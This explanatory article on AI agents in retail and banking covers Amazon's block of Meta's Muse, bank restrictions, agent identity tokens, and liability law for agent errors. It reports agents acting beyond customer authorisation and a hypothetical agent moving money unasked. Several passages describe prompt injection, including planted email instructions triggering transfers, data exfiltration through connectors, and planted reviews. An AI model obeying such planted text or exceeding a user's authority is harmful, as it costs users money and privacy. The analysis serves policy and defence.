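At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about actions by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those allegations could support a legal claim if true, but Amazon still has to prove them.

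Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping options. Muse users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that those conditions bind the shopper, not Meta. Amazon can stop serving a customer who breaks them, but it would need another legal basis for a claim against Meta.

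Amazon compares agents with food delivery apps, which work with the agreement of the restaurants they take orders for. The comparison is imperfect, since a delivery app sells to its own customers, while Muse uses the shopper's existing Amazon account. Amazon also objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent never sees the credentials. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained in April that shopping agents often got prices wrong, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

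Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips most of the ads. Buy for Me, one of Amazon's own shopping agents, buys from other companies' sites, but it identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026). Amazon is therefore asking Meta for much the same treatment that it gives other companies. By contrast, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, let Muse complete purchases.

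### What happened at the banks

Banks faced the same question. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. Other institutions announced restrictions within days. Axios then reported that large banks were detecting agents inside their customers' accounts.

In most of the cases Axios described, customers had given an agent their username and password without the bank's approval. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that there was also evidence that agents had acted without customers' authorisation. One agent had called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Mills said the agents were not hacking or draining accounts.

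Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters on 22 October that major banks were blocking outside agents from accounts and transactions. Only Axios reported that agents had exceeded their instructions. A banking industry source cautioned Reuters that an agent's activity is not necessarily unauthorised if the customer gave the agent the password. According to Gulf News, neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money.

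The firms' measures differ mainly in how much access they still allow:

- **JPMorgan Chase** blocks agents that log in as the customer. They can still read balances and some other data through open banking providers such as Plaid, which pass account data to apps with the customer's permission.
- **Citi** does not let outside agents log in or make transactions. It allows limited read-only access through approved providers.
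- **Bank of America** is restricting agents' access, according to the Financial Times. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person involved whenever money leaves an account.
- **Morgan Stanley** has begun blocking outside agents, according to Axios's sources, although a spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.
- **Charles Schwab**, a brokerage and bank, blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse. It is developing connections through which agents could read balances and do research but not move money.

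Wells Fargo chose not to block agents outright and instead changed its terms to make customers bear the risk.

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, gave the only public count of blocked attempts. National Law Review (2026) reports it as 10 to 20 attempts a week to move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes him as saying "tens and twenties" without limiting the count to attempts to move money. Either figure is tiny compared with Muse's more than 10 million downloads. Perhaps few people give an agent their brokerage password, or perhaps Schwab misses many of the agents that log in. The count covers only the attempts that Schwab noticed, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

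### Why an agent looks like the customer

A bank recognises customers by what they know or have, such as a password and a phone that receives a code. An agent with the password can enter it just as the customer would. If the bank also sends a code, the customer can pass it on, or the agent may be able to read it in her email. The code helps to show that she took part in the login, but it doesn't show who uses the account afterwards.

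Once inside a customer's account, the agent has all of her permissions. The bank's records list its actions as hers, so someone investigating a disputed transfer may be unable to tell which of them made it. Meta says that when Muse browses, its visits "will appear as your activity".

Banks can look for indirect signs, such as a login from a data centre or unnaturally regular clicking. But an agent working in the customer's own browser uses her usual device and internet connection. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for detectors of rare injections. If 1,000 of a bank's 10 million daily logins come from agents, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 human logins would flag about 10,000 of them a day, ten times the number of agent logins. The bank would have to either lock out many customers or let doubtful logins through.

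Even with a perfect detector, a bank would not know whose instructions an agent is following. A customer's own agent, an agent deceived by a web page, and a thief's software with a stolen password could all request the same transfer. Criminals already use fake agents in phishing campaigns, according to National Law Review. These campaigns will probably become more effective if customers get used to giving their passwords to real agents.

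### Security and cheap deposits

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, bases its case for blocking agents on prompt injection. It warns that one successful attack could result in "the account being cleaned out by the fraudster", and says models' resistance to such attacks is "not nearly good enough" (quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*). Controlled tests give this argument some support, but there isn't yet support from confirmed customer losses. Banks also have a duty to keep deposits safe, but can't inspect an agent's safeguards or stop its developer from changing them.

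David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected to treating this activity as an attack. He distinguished agents that customers authorise, such as Muse and Instinct, from rogue agents that break in. Customers who share a password may violate a bank's terms, he wrote, but "these are in no way cyberattacks". The distinction is useful because it would be misleading to count a customer's bill-paying assistant as an intruder. But it only describes how the agent got in, and an authorised agent can still follow malicious instructions in an email.

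Sacks thinks banks should support customer-authorised agents, but that banks worried about the risk could give agents read-only access. He called the power to make changes "a different risk category" that needs care. In practice, his proposal is close to what JPMorgan and Citi already allow.

Banks would also lose money if agents moved their customers' savings. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move balances from checking accounts, which pay roughly 0.1%, to alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. Banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans, and the shift could cost them $47 billion a year, by one estimate.

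JPMorgan is also testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. The Paypers compares the dispute over agents with JPMorgan's earlier attempt to charge Plaid and similar companies for access to customer data. In that dispute, too, the bank cited security while technology firms demanded access.

The security argument can be right even if banks also have a financial motive, and the current blocks are poor evidence of which matters more. Read-only access prevents an agent from emptying a customer's account, but also from moving the customer's savings to a competitor. A better test would be to let agents transfer money only to accounts that the bank had confirmed were in the customer's own name. This would remove much of the risk of theft while leaving the bank exposed to competition. If a bank had reliable confirmation and still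 refused to allow these transfers, that would suggest it was protecting its deposits. Smart Cash is weaker evidence, because JPMorgan can inspect and correct its own tool in ways it cannot with Muse.

No US federal rule now settles whether banks must admit a customer's agent. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to give customers and their authorised third parties free access to account data through a software interface. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without being enforced. In August the bureau sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review. Open issues include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. Even the original rule was about sharing data, so it would not clearly have required banks to let an agent send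 money.

### Giving the agent its own identity

Banks and agent developers could avoid sharing passwords altogether. The middle course under discussion gives an agent its own way in, with fewer powers than its user has. Connecting an agent might then work like this:

1. The agent identifies itself to the bank and names its developer and the customer it is working for.
2. The bank sends the customer to its own login page, so the agent never receives her password.
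3. She chooses which accounts the agent may use and what it may do with them.
4. The bank gives the agent a token, a digital key that works only for those accounts and actions.
5. The bank checks each request against the token and records it under the agent's name.
6. She or the bank can cancel the token at any time without changing her password.

Identification has to be hard to fake. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the automated visitors they want to exclude, but it works only if a visitor gives its real name and chooses to obey. In its file, Amazon tells 99 named agents to stay out of the whole site. Muse is not among them, because Meta has not published a name for it. A bank would need stronger proof, such as a digital signature that an impostor could not copy. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal to companies when a personal agent is acting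 for a customer.

Developers may hesitate to use it, though, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, as Amazon's file shows. A developer has more reason to identify its agent if the site promises some access in return, and the site can offer that access more safely once it knows which agent it is dealing with.

Limiting or revoking an agent's access also depends on the agent having its own identity. A customer who has shared her password can cut off the agent by changing the password, but this may disconnect other services. If each agent has its own token, she can stop one and keep the rest. The bank can also suspend every token held by a product if its developer discovers a serious flaw. If customers had shared their passwords instead, the bank might not know which of them were affected.

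Open banking providers already offer a version of this for data. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP alone does not make a connection read-only, so Schwab would have to set permissions that let agents retrieve balances but not start transactions. A mistake in those permissions could give an agent more power than the customer intended, even if the agent followed the standard correctly.

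### What read-only access leaves exposed

Anthropic and Google both offer read-only finance tools. A user of Anthropic's Personal Finance beta, for example, still has to pay her bills herself. An attacker who deceived such a tool could not use its bank connection to make a transfer.

The attacker might still obtain her records. A bank statement can reveal her employer, her doctor, her debts and when she is away from home. The attacker could use these details to impersonate her bank convincingly, for example by mentioning a purchase she made yesterday, and persuade her to send the money herself. Cancelling the agent's token would stop it from reading anything new, but the attacker would keep any records already taken.

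An agent with read-only access to a customer's bank account may still be able to act elsewhere. If it can send email through another connector, a hostile message could lead it to copy her transactions into an email. The bank's permissions would not prevent this, because the agent used them only to read. Bank records can also contain text that other people wrote, such as a payment reference, so the agent should not trust everything it reads there.

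An agent with read-only access can also cause a loss by making a mistake. If it overlooks a bill due tomorrow and tells the user she has $2,000 to spare, she may spend the money and overdraw her account. The bank would see an ordinary payment that she had made herself.

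## Who bears the loss when an agent acts wrongly

A user who overdraws her account by following her agent's bad advice will probably bear the cost, because she made the payment herself. If the agent made the payment, she might ask her bank, the shop or the agent's developer to cover it. Companies of all three kinds have written contracts that leave her with much or all of the loss. American law overrides some of those terms, but it was written with lost cards and dishonest relatives in mind. No court or regulator has yet decided how that law applies to an AI agent, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*.

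### Contract terms at banks and shops

Wells Fargo, which chose not to block agents outright, put new terms into effect on 24 November 2026. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Under the stricter full section, National Law Review reports, customers use agents "at your own risk", the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised, and it accepts no duty to monitor what agents do. Law or contract treats an authorised transaction as the account holder's own act, so the bank will normally refuse to refund it.

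Realtid also reports that the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds its instructions. She must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof of this, and show it if the bank asks. She remains responsible until the bank hears from her. A spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told her agent to stop but it carries on. Under the reported terms, the answer seems to depend on whether she had also told the bank.

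Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate to use her account, but makes her responsible for all the delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend". The bank gives each delegate a separate username, and the customer can limit some delegates to viewing the account. These limits don't apply to an agent that logs in with the customer's own password.

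More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* describe the rules at other banks:

| Bank | Rule or warning about outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Customers may not share login details. If they do, the bank can treat the agent's actions as authorised, including its mistakes. |
| Citi | The bank can treat an agent's actions as authorised even if it misunderstands the customer. The same applies to anyone who uses login details that leaked from the agent's service. |
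| Bank of America | Customers who share a password are "responsible for activity resulting from that access". |
| PNC | From December 2026, agents may not make transactions unless the bank specifically permits them. |
| Ally and Citizens | Customers may be responsible for what an agent does with their permission. |

Reports differ on when Chase's rule takes effect. National Law Review gives 1 January 2027, while More and Realtid give 27 October 2026. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, has called the consequence for customers who use agents "a liability transfer".

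Citi's terms cover only outside agents. Customers who use the bank's own AI tools take on no extra liability, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. This gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's tools even if an outside agent makes fewer mistakes. The distinction is partly defensible, because Citi can test and correct its own software.

Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target classifies purchases made through AI agents as authorised by the customer. A customer may still be able to return an unwanted item under Target's ordinary policy, but she could not easily argue that she never bought it. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases, although the article gives no limits or conditions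 for that protection.

### The developers' terms

Developers also protect themselves by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI companies, which it does not name. Under these terms, the business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. A business that lets an agent chase invoices would therefore struggle to recover a loss from the agent's supplier.

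Consumer contracts often cap the company's liability instead. OpenAI's general Terms of Use of December 2024, which predate Dots, limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer on the $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year, so under that cap she would bear $2,760 of a $3,000 loss even if OpenAI were entirely at fault. Some consumer protection laws prevent companies from enforcing such limits, so how much she could recover would depend on where she lives and what kind of claim she brings.

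### What Regulation E protects

For consumers' bank accounts in the United States, the main limit on these contracts is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Regulation E, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, treats a transfer as unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

1. A person other than the consumer initiates it.
2. That person has no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The consumer receives no benefit from it.

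The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it. When a card or password is lost or stolen, she bears at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she may have to bear all later losses that a report would have prevented. A customer who promptly reported an unauthorised transfer of $3,000 would get back at least $2,950, but these rules would not entitle her to anything if the transfer was authorised.

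An important exception applies when a customer gives someone else her card or password. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary on the regulation applies this even when the person goes beyond what she allowed. If a woman lends her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, she bears the whole loss. This is why Wells Fargo's terms put so much weight on when a customer revokes an agent's access.

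The Act also forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a bank can't use a contract to make a transfer authorised if it meets the three conditions for being unauthorised. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge that their terms apply only as far as the law allows, according to Realtid. For ordinary consumer transfers, the banks hardly need their new terms if the access exception covers agents, and they can't use the terms to create an exception if it doesn't. The terms matter more for business accounts, which Regulation E does not protect. They may also discourage customers from claiming refunds they are entitled to.

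In a lawsuit over an unauthorised transfer, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised or that the conditions for charging the customer apply. That should help the customer, since the bank's records may not distinguish her actions from her agent's. But many disputes will never reach a public court. Wells Fargo requires binding arbitration for most disputes and has customers waive their right to join class actions. An arbitrator's decision does not bind later courts, so banks and customers could dispute liability for agents' actions for years without an authoritative answer. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that financial lawyers still expect litigation.

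### Whether an agent is a person with authority

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software. This does not settle who bears the loss, because a court would still have to decide who initiated the transfer. There are three candidates:

- **The user.** If the agent is only her tool, she initiated the transfer through it, and it is her own transaction. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The appeals court that called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person" reasoned similarly, but about the anti-hacking laws.
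- **The developer.** A company is a person under Regulation E. If the developer's computers log in with the user's password, the bank can argue that she gave the developer access, so the exception applies.
- **The attacker.** If a stranger's email caused the transfer, the user can argue that the stranger initiated it and used her agent as his tool. She never gave him her password, so the exception would not cover him.

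Calling the agent a tool favours the bank when the agent itself makes a mistake, because the mistake then looks like the user's, but not when an attacker uses the agent, because that looks like theft.

The same disagreement affects whether an agent acted with authority. A human assistant generally has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes his employer wants, given what she has told him. He might still be within that authority if he pays a convincing forged invoice, but not if he empties her account on the instructions of a stranger's note. Software has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a court might instead ask what the user's instructions could reasonably cover.

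Under the commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the card or password from the consumer through fraud or robbery. A user could compare a deceived agent to a stolen card. The bank could reply that the attacker never obtained the password and only tricked the agent into using it, as someone might trick a human assistant. Neither comparison is exact, because a card can't be tricked and a human assistant would have noticed many of the instructions that agents follow.

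### Paying by credit card

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but it doesn't count use as unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that the person has authority. An issuer may therefore treat an agent's mistaken purchase as authorised if the user saved her card in the agent's wallet. In Kiplinger, Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, calls this "the new refund trap".

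Someone who pays by credit card can still dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. A bank transfer doesn't offer this protection. If an agent orders one pair of shoes and the shop charges for two, the cardholder has a good case. If the agent orders two pairs by mistake and the shop delivers both, the shop has done what the agent asked, so she has to rely on the shop's returns policy or the issuer's goodwill.

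A debit card takes money directly from the user's bank account, and Regulation E applies. Kiplinger reports Painter's advice to give an agent a separate checking account with a small balance. This limits the loss whatever the law turns out to be, but only if the account can't draw automatically on the user's other money through an overdraft or a linked savings account.

### Contracts that an agent makes

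Even if the user could reverse a payment, she might still owe the money under a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting or responding without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. If a user's agent clicks "I agree" on a website, the user has probably agreed to the website's terms.

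Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the other party promptly, not have benefited from what she received, and follow reasonable instructions about returning it. A contract cannot remove this protection.

The section protects an individual who makes an error herself, such as a customer who types 11 instead of 1 into an old-fashioned order form. It fits a browser agent less well because the agent made the error. Many shops also display a review page before checkout, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the order even if the agent clicks through it. The user could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is most helpful when the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order for 400 birthday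 cakes might alert the seller, but a flight booked for the wrong Friday would not.

### Claims against the developer

A user who can't recover the money from her bank or the seller may sue the developer for negligence. She would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused her loss. One test that American judges use compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the expected loss it would prevent. If *P* is the reduction in the probability of a loss of size *L*, omitting the precaution is careless when:

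*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a payment check costs $1 per user per year and lowers the annual chance of a $3,000 loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The check prevents an expected loss of $2.40 per user per year, which is more than it costs, so a developer that left it out would look negligent. These figures are invented, and to make this argument a real claimant would need the developer's failure rates, which are mostly unpublished.

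A claimant might argue under product liability law that the agent's design was defective because a safer, reasonable alternative existed, such as software that limited payments to recipients the user had already saved. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, according to Dickinson Wright. But that case concerned a teenager's death, and many states restrict negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. They expect the parties to rely on their contract, where the developer's liability cap applies.

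Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law covers users as well as developers, so it could also count against the owner of an agent that harms a stranger.

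In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

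The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. If a defective agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim under the directive, but a person whose agent sent $3,000 to a thief would have to rely on another law. OpenAI opened Dots to Europeans on 2 December, a week before the cut-off, so a court may have to decide whether a later major update counts as a new product.

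### One $3,000 transfer, three causes

Suppose a user gives a personal agent her bank password and asks it to arrange a roof repair. Soon afterwards, $3,000 leaves her checking account in an ordinary electronic transfer.

If an agent obeys an instruction planted in an email and sends the user's money to a stranger, the user can argue that the stranger initiated the transfer, had no authority and gave her nothing in return, so she should lose at most $50 if she reported it promptly. The bank can reply that she gave the agent access, and that the exception for people given access applies even when they go beyond their instructions. It might also treat the agent's actions as her own and argue that she was deceived into paying. Wells Fargo's 2025 terms already stated that a transfer the customer makes while deceived is not unauthorised, according to La Nación's *Wells Fargo hace un movimiento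 importante para enviar dinero desde EE.UU* (2025).

She can argue that the developer knew about prompt injection and still let text from a stranger trigger a payment. The developer can point to its warnings and liability cap, and perhaps to a record showing that she pressed Confirm. That record would be weaker evidence if the confirmation prompt did not show where the account number came from. No court has settled who initiates a transfer when an attacker manipulates an agent, or whether an agent that follows a planted instruction is a defective product.

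**The agent misunderstood her.** She wrote "book the roofer for April", wanting the agent to find a date, but it paid a $3,000 deposit. The bank's case is strongest here because there was no thief, she had given the agent access, and the deposit secured a service she wanted. If the agent counts as a person to whom she gave access, the exception applies. If it is only a tool, she made the payment herself. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives a similar hypothetical, in which an agent finds that a credit card has no available credit and moves money from a bank account to complete the purchase.

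The user's most practical step is to ask the roofer for a refund. He may agree, but the agent has probably made a binding contract, and he had no reason to suspect a mistake. She could argue to the developer that a competent agent would have asked before paying such a large deposit. The developer could answer that roofers often require deposits and that she could have set a rule against payments. A human assistant might have made the same mistake, and it is unsettled how well an agent must understand ordinary language to avoid a court finding it defective.

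**The agent's service leaked her password.** A thief copied it from the developer's systems, logged in and sent himself the money. This is the user's best case against the bank, because the thief is a person, he had no authority, and she never gave him the password. Under the commentary on Regulation E, a bank also can't increase a customer's liability because she was negligent, for example by writing her PIN on her card, which is at least as careless as trusting a large company with a password.

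Citi's terms allow it to treat the thief's actions as authorised, but the ban on waivers makes this one of the hardest of the new terms to enforce against a consumer. Customers may still have to fight for a refund. In 2022, thieves took $45,000 from Kartik Gada's account using login details they had obtained from a backup of his phone. Wells Fargo refused to reimburse him because the details were valid, as Dark Reading's *When Banking Laws Don't Protect Consumers From Cybertheft* reports.

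The thieves in that case used wire transfers, which banks say fall outside the Act. The user might therefore recover $2,950 after a theft by ordinary transfer but nothing after the same theft by wire. This exclusion may be narrowing. Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026), in *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims*, describe a Bank of America customer who lost $106,000 after a caller took control of his phone. The bank had denied his claim because the transfers were wires.

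The developer is also more exposed to claims in this version, because it held the password and controlled the system from which the thief took it. The user could sue it for negligent security, and a bank that refunded her might try to recover the money from it. But the bank has no contract with the developer, and both the user and the bank would need evidence that the thief got the password from the developer's system and not from her phone.

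### People who agreed to nothing

An agent can also harm people outside these contracts. Suppose the manipulated agent sends a fake invoice to everyone in the user's address book, and a friend pays it. The friend never accepted a developer's liability cap or turned off an approval prompt. He can sue the user for careless use of the agent and the developer for careless design. In California, neither could argue in defense that the agent acted autonomously.

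Courts have little sympathy for people who blame their software, even if the user feels that she is a victim too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Dickinson Wright cites, a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what its website's chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was, in effect, responsible for its own answer. But an ordinary user can't test Muse the way an airline can test a chatbot before putting it on its website. If the user followed the developer's advice and couldn't have foreseen the attack, the friend might fail to prove that the user was careless.

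Hacking laws are an uncertain remedy because they generally require intentional or knowing conduct. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is testing this by suing OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws over the behaviour of its agents. OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, partly to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. Some of the incidents behind these suits did not involve Dots or other consumer agents, but a ruling on who is responsible for an agent's actions could still affect people who use those products.

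Some third parties will never know that they have a claim. A seller might lose a $60 sale because of a planted review like those in the StakeBench tests. For any liability rule to help her much, she would have to learn about the attack, connect it to a particular purchase and show that the agent would otherwise have bought from her.

### Bills and official views

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal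 and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop operators or developers.

As described, the bill would do little for the user who lost $3,000. Misunderstanding a request to book a roofer is not hacking, and making a bank transfer with a password she supplied probably isn't either. The bill might help the owner of a website that an agent broke into.

Hawley's argument is broader than the bill. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he compares agents with other products and says that reckless makers should pay for the harm, and that users who deploy agents recklessly should also be liable. He made this case at a Senate hearing on 30 September, which ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The White House and the industry prefer voluntary commitments.

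The bill was still pending on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senator Mark Warner's proposal addresses the problems of personal agents more directly. He wants to create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests ahead of its own. This duty could matter if a developer earned a fee from one shop and its agent passed over a cheaper one. It would help less with an honest mistake, unless the law also set a standard of care.

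Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes liability exemptions for AI companies. He told a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety was to hold them "liable for what they build and generate", FedScoop reports. His remark leaves open whether a bank should refund a customer when a rogue agent makes an unauthorised transfer. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible for such a transfer, she cited "a lot of unanswered questions" and took no position. According to National Law Review, regulators have said privately that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification.

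### Who should pay

The case for leaving losses with users is that they choose the agent, decide which accounts it can reach, write its instructions and benefit from its work. If someone else always paid, users would have less reason to set a spending limit or read an approval prompt. The main objection is that users can't see most of the danger. In the experiments on supervision, people missed many harmful actions even when they were watching, and users can't inspect the developer's classifiers or read every page that their agents read.

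Banks could pay instead and spread the cost across millions of customers. Regulation E already works roughly this way for stolen cards, which gives banks a financial reason to detect fraud. A bank can also stop a suspicious transfer before it leaves, and already has a procedure for refunds. But it can't inspect or repair the agent. If banks had to insure every agent that customers connected, developers would get protection they hadn't paid for, and banks would have another reason to keep agents out. People who never use agents would help cover the losses through higher fees or lower interest.

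Developers have the most control over how an agent behaves. They can retrain the model, limit its tools and add a check to every customer's agent at once. In the $1 payment check example, a developer that bears none of the loss saves nothing directly by adding the check. If it had to refund its customers, it would save $2.40 for each dollar spent. Hawley predicts that liability would make companies give more attention to training their agents. The example supports his prediction as long as the refunds are large enough and users claim them.

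The main objection to developer liability is that developers don't control what users ask for. A developer that had to refund every regretted purchase would face false claims and might raise prices or refuse useful tasks. Small companies might not be able to afford the risk, leaving the market to Meta, OpenAI and Google. Liability also does little when no company with money is behind the agent, as with some open-source software that users run themselves.

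This objection is strongest for misunderstood requests and weakest for manipulation and leaked passwords, where the user has done nothing unusual and the developer designed the system that failed. Lawmakers could therefore make developers pay when an attacker manipulated the agent or stole a password from them. Users would bear losses caused by their own unclear instructions, up to a fixed amount, and banks would pay if they ignored a customer's notice to cut off the agent. Applying this rule would require establishing the cause of each loss. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's records, so the law would also have to give users and banks access to them.
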